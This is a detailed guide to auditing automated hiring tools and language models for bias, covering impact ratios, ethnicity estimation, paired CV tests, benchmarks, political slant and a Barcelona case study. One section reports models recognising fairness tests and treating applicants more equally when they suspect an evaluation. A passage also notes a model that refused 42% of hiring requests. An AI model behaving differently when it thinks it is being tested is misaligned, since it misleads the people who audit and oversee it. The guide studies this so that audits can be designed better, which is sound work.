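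Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps at every point in the range of scores. The reviewer can plot the impact ratio for each possible cut-off and mark the ones in use. An employer thinking of raising its cut-off should know if the ratio stays above 0.9 until the top tenth of scores and then drops sharply. Some employers have no fixed cut-off, because a recruiter reads down a ranked list until there are enough people to interview. The reviewer then needs the list as it stood on the day and a record of how far down the recruiter read.

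The cut-off also determines which applicants a scoring flaw harms. If the tool deducts three points for a career break and the cut-off is 60, an applicant who would have scored 62 gets 59 and is not interviewed, while the outcome is the same for applicants who would have scored 90 or 30.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested two ways of finding decisions changed by protected traits or their close proxies, using US census records. The first ranked people by the share of their score that came from those traits and proxies. It ranked a changed decision above an unchanged one only 26.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Barach attributes this to the method ignoring how close people were to the cut-off. The second ranked people by how many points the traits and proxies had added or removed, and was right 96.3% of the time. That figure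 is inflated because Barach used the same calculation to define which decisions had changed.

### Comparing mistakes

If the reviewer has a trustworthy record of who was qualified, they can compare the true positive rate across groups, which is the share of qualified people in each group whom the tool selected. Selection rates alone don't show whether the tool's decisions were correct.

Suppose a random sample of 600 male and 400 female applicants takes a skills test, and 240 men and 160 women pass. The tool had selected 168 of those men (70%) and 96 of those women (60%), so it missed 30% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women. The z-test gives about 2.1 for this difference, so chance is a fairly unlikely explanation. The reviewer should make the same comparison among people who failed the test, in case the tool wrongly selects one group more often. Only 400 of the 1,000 people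 count towards the first comparison, so testing error rates takes a larger sample than testing selection rates.

Many systems outside hiring also record the true outcome for only some cases. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A fraud team that investigates every flagged claim learns how many of those claims were honest, but not how many frauds the system missed. To estimate that number, it would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

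Facial recognition is easier to test, because staff can often check whether an alert was correct. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The agency alleged that the system produced more than 900 alerts in five days for a single stored image, and that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers. To measure that difference, a reviewer would need a log of what staff found after each alert.

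Recorded outcomes can also be biased. The data behind the ProPublica dispute recorded 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of white defendants as reoffending within two years. If the police were more likely to catch or charge Black people for the same behaviour, part of that difference would come from policing, as would part of any error rate a reviewer calculated from these records.

### When nobody recorded people's groups

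All these comparisons require the reviewer to know who belongs to which group. Reviewers often lack this information, and most of New York's published audits are missing it for some applicants. Missing group data can also weaken a legal case. When customers accused the insurer Allstate of charging racially discriminatory premiums, the company had no record of policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the people who might have had a claim.

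The simplest way to learn which group people belong to is to ask them. Self-reported data are usually the most accurate for those who answer, although the categories on a form may not suit everyone. But many people don't answer or are never asked. Only 40% of pymetrics applicants had stated their race, partly because each employer decided whether the vendor could ask. People who decline may also differ from those who answer. Gerchick and colleagues recommend comparing the selection rate for applicants with no recorded group to the rate for everyone else. If the two are far apart, the reviewer should be wary of results based only on people who answered.

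The law may restrict asking people about protected traits. US credit law bars lenders from considering these traits and so largely keeps them from collecting the information, though mortgage lenders must report it. In the EU, ethnicity and health data are subject to the strict conditions described earlier. American employers may soon have less reason to keep such records, because the EEOC also plans to propose dropping the record-keeping duties tied to the Uniform Guidelines, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*.

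A reviewer who can't ask applicants their race may be able to estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. Suppose, in a simplified example with two groups, that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 of the country's Black people and 0.5 in every 10,000 of its white people. The weights are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 0.8/1.1, or 73%. The reviewer can count this person as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one.

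These estimates are too uncertain for decisions about individuals, but they can be useful for large groups. In the United States they tend to work better for Hispanic and Asian people, who more often have distinctive surnames, than for Black people, many of whom share surnames with white people. Assigning people to the wrong group tends to make gaps look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, the groups are equal in size, and the reviewer's method puts a fifth of each group in the other. The measured rates would be 48% and 42%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.80 to 0.875. If the mistakes are related to income or district, they can make the gap look either smaller or larger. The reviewer should first test the method on applicants who stated their ethnicity to see how often it is right.

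The law on using estimated ethnicity varies. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts names BISG as a way to estimate ethnicity when measuring who sees the adverts. Local Law 144 audits can't use such estimates. In the EU, it would be prudent to treat inferred and stated ethnicity as equally sensitive.

A trusted intermediary can avoid some of these problems. A statistics office or university data centre, for example, might already hold reliable records of people's groups. The employer sends it a list of applicants and outcomes. The intermediary matches the list to its own records and gives the reviewer only the counts for each group, leaving out very small counts. Neither the employer nor the vendor learns anyone's ethnicity.

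The result is only as accurate as the intermediary's records, and it leaves out people the intermediary can't match, who may be disproportionately recent immigrants or people who have changed their name. The intermediary also needs legal permission to link the records, and in Europe the rule against giving "other parties" access may apply to it. Setting this up is probably too slow for a single purchase, but a large employer or a group of vendors could use the same arrangement every year.

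### How much the missing people could matter

If none of these methods works, the reviewer can at least calculate how far the missing information could change the result. In Gerchick and colleagues' formula, a group with *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, has a true selection rate between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*), where *x* is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all.

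Suppose the tool selected 100 of a group's 200 known applicants, nobody recorded the group of another 100 applicants, and the top group's selection rate is 0.55. The reported impact ratio is 0.50/0.55, or 0.91. If all 100 unrecorded applicants belong to the group, its rate is 100/300 if none of them were selected and 200/300 if all of them were, which gives ratios of 0.61 and 1.21. The reported ratio is above four-fifths, but the true ratio could be well below it, or the group could have a higher selection rate than the supposed top group.

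The ratio could still fall outside this range, because the formula keeps the top group's rate fixed. If that group also had 200 known applicants and some of the unknown people belonged to it, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.39.

The extremes are unlikely, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. If only half of the unknown applicants belonged to the group, and the top rate stayed the same, the range would narrow to between 0.73 and 1.09. Assumptions about unknown applicants also make a big difference in real audits. Among published New York audits that gave enough information, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The share fell to 28% if their groups were distributed like those of known applicants. A reviewer should give both the full range and a more plausible one, and explain the assumption behind the 
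second. Following up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer would narrow the range more than any formula could.

### When test data can replace real records

A new tool has no operating records, and a small employer may have too few. Local Law 144 allows test data in such cases. For good test data, a reviewer might take several hundred real CVs for similar jobs, with their owners' permission and self-reported demographic groups, and run them through the version of the tool that the employer will use. The results show how the tool treats those CVs, but not how many such people will apply or what recruiters will do with the scores.

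Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number function to generate applicants' scores. Such scores are worthless for testing a tool for bias, because the tool never scored anyone. If the reviewer draws everyone's score from the same random distribution, the groups will come out nearly equal however biased the tool is. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. This is suspicious, because chance nearly always produces small differences. With seven groups of 200 people and a true rate of 50% in each, the chance that all seven counts match is about one in 80 million.

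A buyer can ask to see ten of the test inputs with the tool's scores, and run them again. The reviewer should also compare the test CVs with real ones for length, format, career breaks and foreign qualifications, because the test can't detect that the tool mishandles a feature if none of the test CVs has it.

To check that the test can find bias, the reviewer can also secretly deduct ten points from every woman's score and repeat the analysis. If the impact ratio hardly moves, the test wouldn't have detected a real penalty of that size either.

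### After finding a gap

Once chance looks unlikely, the reviewer can compare people who are alike in the ways that matter for the job. In the example with 1,000 men and 400 women, suppose the job is in a warehouse and some applicants have a forklift licence:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 230 of 500 (46%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| Without a licence | 70 of 500 (14%) | 42 of 300 (14%) |
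| All applicants | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 88 of 400 (22%) |

The tool selects men and women at the same rate once the reviewer accounts for licences. The whole gap arises because half of the men have a licence, compared with a quarter of the women. Reviewers can use regression to make this kind of comparison with many factors at once. New York's financial regulator used it after customers complained that the Apple Card discriminated against women, and found no unlawful discrimination.

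But explaining a gap doesn't justify it. If the table divided people by whether they had taken a career break, the arithmetic could be the same, but the employer would still have to show that career breaks matter for the job. A reviewer who adjusts for every variable the tool uses can make almost any gap disappear.

The next step is to check whether the criterion is valid, meaning that it measures something the job requires. Often no one has checked this before, because the Uniform Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), don't require a validity study if there is no adverse impact. Requiring a licence is easy to defend if the job involves driving a forklift. For a general score, the reviewer can compare the scores of people the employer hired with their later performance, preferably measured by something more objective than a manager's rating.

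Checking whether a score predicts job performance takes a lot of people. With 100 hires, a correlation of 0.2 between score and performance is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to 0.38. If only 30 of them are women, the range for women alone is about −0.17 to 0.52, so the reviewer can't tell whether the score predicts their performance. The Guidelines allow for this in a passage that Corada reproduces, which generally leaves studies of whether a test is fair to different groups to test developers and to employers with many people in the same job.

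OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, has advised that a vendor's claim that its test is "validated" is not acceptable evidence. The reviewer needs the validation study itself and should check whether the job and people it covered are similar to those the tool is used for.

A criterion can be valid for most people but not for the group with the low selection rate. Chien and colleagues describe a lawsuit against SafeRent, whose software scored rental applicants. The plaintiffs argued that the software relied on credit histories even for people with government housing vouchers, although the voucher guaranteed the landlord's monthly payment. If so, credit history was much less informative about those tenants. SafeRent settled in 2024 and agreed to change how it scored applicants with vouchers.

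The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would make this step much less important in US law. According to Mondaq, selection procedures would be presumed job-related under the opinion's approach, and employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. Employers still have a practical reason to check, because a score that doesn't predict good work wastes money whatever its impact ratio.

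If the criterion is valid, the reviewer should look for an alternative that works about as well with a smaller gap. Chien and colleagues explain that one may exist because several models can be almost equally accurate while working in different ways and producing different gaps between groups. For the CV tool, the vendor could try removing the career-break variable, changing the label or giving some skills more weight, then compare the accuracy and impact ratio of each version. Some lenders already search for alternatives this way.

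Suppose the current tool has a ratio of 0.73 and correctly identifies 71% of qualified people, while another version has a ratio of 0.84 and identifies 70%. The employer would need a good reason to keep the current tool. If the other version identified only 60%, the choice would be harder, and the employer would have to make it.

The best of 50 versions will look better than it is, partly through luck, so the reviewer should test it on records not used in the search. Failing to find a better version is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers don't yet have efficient methods for finding every better version. Operating records alone aren't enough. Bommasani and colleagues had millions of them but couldn't determine whether the scores were valid or whether a less discriminatory model was available, because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability and couldn't see how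 the vendor had developed its models.

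## Testing language models with constructed inputs

The reviewer has to construct inputs to find out whether the CV tool would have scored the same applicant differently under another name, because operating records can't show this. Constructed inputs also suit general chat systems, which answer mostly in prose and usually have no list of accepted and rejected people to analyse.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. White applicants did worse than Black and Hispanic ones at the highest cut-off and better at the next one down. The researchers couldn't tell whether the ratings were biased or the groups differed in their qualifications. They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes. They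 kept the qualifications the same, so a consistent difference between versions could only come from the details they had changed.

### Running a paired test

A paired test of the CV tool has five steps:

1. Collect several hundred realistic CVs for the jobs the employer fills, including many near the pass mark. A CV that passes or fails under every name can't expose a small bias.
2. Make two versions of each CV that differ only in a group marker, such as the name.
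3. Send each version through the actual product in a separate session, with the employer's own job description and settings. Repeat this several times, because a language model can answer the same request differently.
4. Turn the answers into outcomes with a rule fixed in advance. For example, a version might pass if it scores at least 60 in three of five runs.
5. Compare the two versions of each CV and count the pairs with different outcomes.

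The rule should also cover refusals. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) left one model out of an analysis because the model refused 42% of the requests. If a tool refuses one group more often, leaving out the refusals would hide that difference.

Suppose the reviewer tests 500 pairs and gets these results:

| | Version B passes | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version A passes | 212 | 38 |
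| Version A fails | 20 | 230 |

Version A passes 250 times and version B 232 times, a gap of 3.6 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different outcomes. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, 38 and 20, the statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 18² / 58 = 5.6

If the marker made no difference, a value this large would occur about 2 times in 100. Some reviewers subtract one from the difference before squaring it, which gives 5.0 and a p-value of about 0.03, so reviewers should state in the plan which version they will use. The two-sample z-test for operating records would be a mistake here because it treats the 1,000 CVs as unrelated. It gives a *z* of only 1.1 and a p-value of about 0.25.

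Detecting smaller gaps takes more pairs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 pairs through each of 14 models. With a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, only the applicant with a distinctively White name passed in 953 pairs, and only the one with a distinctively Black name passed in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. At the same rates, a test of 500 pairs would produce about 20 pairs of the first kind and 9 of the second, and would detect the gap only about half the time. A test of about 1,000 pairs would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

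The reviewer should also check that the model recognises the group each marker is meant to signal. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked four models to identify the group in a sample of their test CVs. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American ones and 8% for White ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing the "White" and "Black" CVs in that set therefore partly compares an unclear marker with a clear one.

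A tool that deletes names before scoring will always pass a test that changes only names, but it can still use proxies for race and sex. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple model could still predict applicants' race and sex from the remaining text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar evidence from nine other models. The reviewer should therefore also test pairs that vary a college, a club, a career break or a dialect.

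Paired tests can also use real applications. In a test on census records, Barach checked the 5% of people whose scores were most affected by protected traits and their proxies, and found 55% of those harmed, compared with 6% when choosing records by group. Doing this with CVs would be harder, because the clues to these traits are scattered through the text instead of in labelled columns.

### Whether identical CVs get the same score

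Before comparing groups, the reviewer should send the same CV several times. The campaign group Privacy International did this with two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. It set up ten identical job listings and ten applicants with the same CV, and each applicant applied to one listing. The group's July 2026 report, *Humanless Resources?*, found that the scores varied on both platforms. On Talenteria, they varied enough to decide whether someone was interviewed or rejected.

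Random variation like this is unfair to individuals even if it affects every group equally. If an applicant's scores average 61, with a standard deviation of 3, and the pass mark is 60, the applicant would fail about 37% of the time.

It also makes group differences harder to find, because it adds pairs that differ by chance in both directions. The reviewer can measure this by testing pairs of identical inputs. If 50 of 500 such pairs get different outcomes, most of the 58 differences in the earlier example are probably noise. The imbalance between 38 and 20 would still need an explanation.

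Irrelevant changes in format are also worth testing. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimated job applicants' personalities. Both gave substantially different results for the same person's CV and LinkedIn profile, and Crystal often gave different scores for the same CV as a PDF and as plain text.

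Reliability statistics show how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between applicants. A reliability of 1 means no noise. The typical error is the standard deviation of all scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If scores have a standard deviation of 10, a reliability of 0.80 gives a typical error of 4.5 points, and 0.95 gives 2.2. Rhea and colleagues cite a textbook standard of 0.80 for comparing groups and, for decisions about individuals, a minimum of 0.90 and a desirable level of 0.95.

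### When a poor judge looks fair

A tool that gives every candidate a score of 90 has an impact ratio of 1 but is useless for choosing between them. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) found something close to this when testing the free versions of eight chat systems. Webster wrote three fictitious CVs, for a finance director, a human resources manager and a head of fraud prevention, and submitted each under 18 names and with the name removed. The fast version of Grok gave the finance director and human resources manager CVs the same average score for every group.

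Webster then scored the CVs against the wrong jobs. For the human resources job, Grok gave 92 to the matching CV, 92 to the fraud applicant's and 89 to the finance applicant's. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same CVs 83, 61 and 24. Grok's even scores therefore weren't good evidence of fairness, because it barely separated suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. These were mid-2025 products, but the check is easy to include in any review. The reviewer can add a few dozen plainly unsuitable CVs and see whether the tool rejects them.

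Gemini's fast version scored the weakest CV 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, for all six combinations of sex and ethnicity. Comparing only the named versions with each other would have missed most of that drop.

### What studies of hiring have found

The published studies disagree about which groups language models favour. Gaebler and colleagues' 2024 audit of eight models generally found moderately higher ratings for women than for men, and for Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than for White ones. The pattern in GPT-3.5 persisted through several changes to the instructions, including a reminder to follow EEOC guidelines.

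Gao and colleagues found that their version of GPT-3.5 favoured White and male names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. The GPT-3.5 result is the opposite of what Gaebler and colleagues found with a version of the same model. Gaebler and colleagues used full applications and a five-point scale, while Gao and colleagues used short profiles and a yes-or-no question.

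Realistic instructions can reveal bias that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found little bias with simple prompts. They then added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning sounded neutral, so reading it would not have exposed the bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* found that five models also favoured women when assessing Japanese-format CVs, and that telling the models to be fair didn't solve the problem.

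Some later tests found much less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

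These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out the problem that Karvonen and Marks found. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles in each field. They planted artificial gaps of known size to check their method. The method measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. A vendor that cites a study like this should still test its own prompts.

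Measured bias also depends on the type of output. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, most of them fairly old, for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1% to 3%, while the job lists tilted only slightly towards management for men. A vendor could truthfully report the job-list results and omit the salary gap.

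The salary gap came partly from the applicant's name, title and pronouns, and partly from descriptions, such as "technical" and "understanding", that differed between the male and female CVs. When the researchers used the same descriptions for both sexes, the name, title and pronouns alone accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The first result alone would therefore have overstated the effect of the applicant's sex.

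Roy and colleagues found that when a model chose between two CVs, its choice depended on which one came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first-listed candidate had an advantage at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. If a product ranks applicants in batches, the reviewer should submit each batch in several orders. Roy and colleagues also found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. A pass-or-fail test may therefore miss changes that a score would show.

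### When a model recognises the test

A model may treat two CVs that are identical except for the name differently from real applications, because they look like a test of discrimination. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting charity. When the requests differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the gap linked to race was $36. The gap was $121 when Lukk disguised the test by mixing different stories.

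Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what the requests were for. The answers described obvious tests as checks for fairness or bias 89% of the time, and disguised tests 2% of the time. But recognition of the tests may not explain all the equal treatment. The models also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby, and equal ranks are reasonable for otherwise identical applications.

More direct evidence comes from a different kind of bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values affected their answers. Adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested.

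The reviewer can disguise a test by giving four CVs of different quality names from four groups, then rotating the names across batches. Over the whole test, each group appears equally often with each CV and in each position, but no single batch contains two near-identical CVs. If the product scores one person at a time, sending the two versions of a CV in separate sessions has much the same effect.

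The reviewer should be wary of a precise figure for how often a model recognises tests. In the same study by Vohra and Ravikiran, using a multiple-choice question raised the rate for disguised tests from 2% to 70%, and gave a rate of 74% for batches with no difference between groups. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that wrote the "real" comparison conversations could change which models looked best at spotting tests.

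### Stereotype benchmarks

Benchmarks are ready-made sets of questions. One of the best known, BBQ, describes a situation involving people from two groups and asks which person did something, without giving enough information to know. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the stereotyped person scores lower.

Many current models get these questions right. Guey, Bougault and colleagues ran ten bias tests on ten leading models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026). BBQ and a similar benchmark, BiasAsker, showed almost no bias because most models nearly always gave neutral answers. The other eight tests all detected some bias related to sex and occupation, so a good BBQ score is weak evidence of how a model will write a reference letter.

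The tests also gave different results for which models were worse. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), no better than chance. The direction of bias varied too. In most tests that forced a choice between equal candidates, models favoured women, while in tests of free writing they tended to follow traditional stereotypes. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so weak agreement could have gone unnoticed, but a buyer shouldn't choose a model because it came first on one of these benchmarks.

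The test questions may be faulty. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that many common benchmarks represent groups unevenly or contain labelling errors. Public questions can also leak into training data, which lets a model learn the expected answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Treating everyone identically is also sometimes wrong. For example, a health assistant should give different advice about cervical screening to people with and without a cervix. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses a benchmark to test whether models distinguish between groups when different treatment is justified.

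### Judging open-ended text

The simplest way to turn the CV tool's summaries into data for testing is to count words. Keita and colleagues counted adjectives for warmth and for agency, meaning drive and independence, and found more warmth and less agency in recommendations for women. Much of the difference came from the models repeating adjectives that the researchers had put in the CVs, so the reviewer should exclude words copied from the input. Word counts also miss context, so "not very decisive" would count as agency.

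People can judge tone better, but they have stereotypes of their own. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents made-up identities and asked them to choose between two everyday actions, such as booking childcare online or by text message. They found 506 situations in which agents' choices differed by race, gender identity or politics. They then showed 306 of these to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 judgments about which of two cases more deserved a review.

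The participants found problems that a ranking by size would have missed. For example, they were more concerned when every agent in a group made the same choice. But they sometimes accepted a difference because it matched their own beliefs. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought it was realistic. On repeated comparisons, participants picked the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

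The 506 cases don't show how common such differences are, because the researchers discarded situations with small gaps and tried again up to three times. The agents also played assigned characters, while a real assistant would have to infer its user's background.

For the CV tool, the reviewer can remove names and pronouns from the summaries and have several people rate each one without knowing which version it came from. The raters should include people from the groups concerned. The reviewer should compare ratings group by group and report serious disagreements, because an average can hide an objection that only a few raters could notice.

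A language model can rate thousands of summaries cheaply, but the order of the texts may affect its ratings, and it may miss the same problems as the model under test. It may also give machine-like prose higher scores. Privacy International found that both recruitment platforms scored generic CVs written by ChatGPT above human-written ones, even though the generic CVs left out the names of employers and universities. A sensible check is to have people rate 200 of the summaries and compare their ratings with the model's, separately for each group. If the model scores summaries about women five points lower than people do, but doesn't do the same for summaries about men, its ratings would create a false gap between the two groups.

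### Measuring political slant

Tests for slant also use pairs. The reviewer picks disputed topics and writes matching requests from each side, such as an essay in favour of raising inheritance tax and another in favour of cutting it. Raters then compare the responses for strength of argument, number of caveats and refusals. Suppose a system refuses only the left-wing request on 3 of 100 topics and only the right-wing request on 12. The exact version of McNemar's test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.035.

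People disagree about what neutral answers would look like. Equal treatment makes sense for a question about values, such as how much to tax inheritance. For a question of fact, giving both sides equal space can mislead readers if most of the evidence supports one side. The political centre also differs from place to place, so a position that is moderate in Sweden may be radical in Texas. A system could treat both sides equally by refusing every political request, but it would then be useless for those requests. The federal rules on neutrality for language models don't settle these questions, so the reviewer should publish the topics and the marking guide.

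The choice of topics can determine the result. If most of the questions concern issues on which one party's position is unpopular, a system that follows majority opinion will look biased against that party. Reviewers could reduce this problem by having people from each side propose half the topics and check that the paired requests are equally reasonable.

Some developers publish their own tests. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, which rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89%. A Claude model did the main grading, so a buyer should also want results from an unrelated grader. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all replies, including recipes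 and computer code. If one reply in a hundred were about politics, up to 1% of political replies could be biased.

Outside researchers have reported less reassuring results. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, though less so when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. The study measures readers' perceptions, which matter for a public service but don't establish whether the answers were accurate.

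Political questionnaires are weaker evidence. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely instead of choosing from a list, and when the questions were reworded. Few users ask a chat system to fill in a questionnaire, so the reviewer should test requests that people actually make. All of these studies used older models, so a buyer should repeat the tests on the current one.

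The main worry with the CV tool is how it treats applicants' politics. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work that found hiring bias linked to political affiliation. The reviewer can make pairs of CVs that list the same volunteer work for rival parties, then compare the scores and the warmth of the summaries. Stereotypes about partisans are a separate problem. In the study by Alexander and colleagues, only 25% of the "very conservative" agents completed the census online, while all the agents from every other political group did. An assistant that made the same assumption might send a conservative user a paper form without asking.

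### Names, wording and updates

Names can suggest class, age or immigration history as well as ethnicity. Webster notes that people perceive names common among highly educated Black mothers as less distinctively Black than names common among less educated ones. If the test uses only the most distinctive names, a lower score might reflect assumptions about class. Gaebler and colleagues used voter records to choose the 20 names most predictive of each group. These names indicate the group clearly but may be less typical of it. The reviewer can use names from families with different levels of education and check whether the result depends on a few of them. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group, so one odd name is unlikely to explain the result. Titles can also mislead, because "Mrs" indicates that a woman is married.

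Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. The reviewer should write at least three versions of any instructions that the employer might reword, and use the same CVs with each. Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find that rewording reversed the result for Black names, but the groups had received different applications in that part of the test. When they compared matching applications, the effect almost disappeared.

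The reviewer should keep newly written test CVs private so that they don't end up in a later model's training data. Publishing the method and a few examples lets others judge the work while the rest of the CVs stay private.

A model update can reverse a result. Gao and colleagues found that the gap for OpenAI's models went from 2.1 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and was almost zero in 2026. If the vendor's software switches automatically to the newest model, the deployer should rerun the same pairs before relying on the old result.

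## Two hiring systems where the totals looked fair

Two published reviews applied these methods to hiring systems that employers used, one from Barcelona's public employment agency and the other from pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests. In both, the overall figures passed the four-fifths rule, but larger gaps appeared when the reviewers divided the records by job or type of job.

### Barcelona's public employment agency

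Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered jobseekers with employers' vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person considered for ten jobs appears ten times.

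The review followed candidates through seven stages and noted what the agency couldn't see at each one:

| Stage | Who decides | What the agency couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A vacancy arrives | Employer | Whether the requirements were discriminatory, because nobody had to check |
| 2. An analyst takes it on | Agency | How one analyst's decisions compared with another's |
| 3. The analyst picks search terms | Analyst | Which terms the analyst used |
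| 4. The analyst searches TalentClue | Analyst and platform | Which filters the analyst used, and how the platform ranks people |
| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | Platform | Whom the search left out |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | Why the analyst chose or rejected anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Most of what happened to shortlisted people |

TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. Nobody recorded whether they did.

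Galdón-Clavell first compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force. Women made up 51.5% of the candidates and 47.6% of the labour force, a close match. People over 55 made up 15.6% of the labour force, which would have meant about 77,000 records, but the data contained none. Galdón-Clavell suggests that older people may not have registered, that searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or that somebody may have cut them from the dataset. Their complete absence looks more like the effect of a fixed rule than of many separate decisions by analysts. The agency could probably find out why they are missing by counting the over-55s in its registration database.

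The hiring total looked fair. Women made up 49.8% of the people hired, and the small drop from 51.5% was not statistically significant. Those shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists for different types of job were less even:

| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.786 |
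| Salary over €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.758 |

Women were at a disadvantage for the full-time and better-paid jobs. The gap was also wide in the 46 to 55 age group, where analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women.

Some of the disparity arose before anyone drew up a shortlist. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of the 20 sectors, so the gap doesn't come only from men and women working in different sectors. A reviewer who checked only which matches were shortlisted would have missed this gap.

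Shortlisting then lowered women's share in real estate and architecture, from 27.0% of matched candidates to 14.6% of shortlisted ones. In healthcare, where women were already 70.7% of matched candidates, it raised their share by 4.9 percentage points.

### How much the Barcelona figures can support

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit like New York's would have passed this system. That is true of an audit of the hiring total, but the table above covers the earlier step of shortlisting. The shortlisting total did not look fair in 2017, when analysts shortlisted about 18% of candidates, with a gap of 6.5 points between men and women. If the two groups were about equal in size, the rates were roughly 21% and 15%, a ratio of about 0.7. A reviewer that year could have found the problem without dividing the jobs by salary. By 2022 the overall rate had fallen to about 9% and the gap to 1.3 points,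 which gives a ratio of about 0.87.

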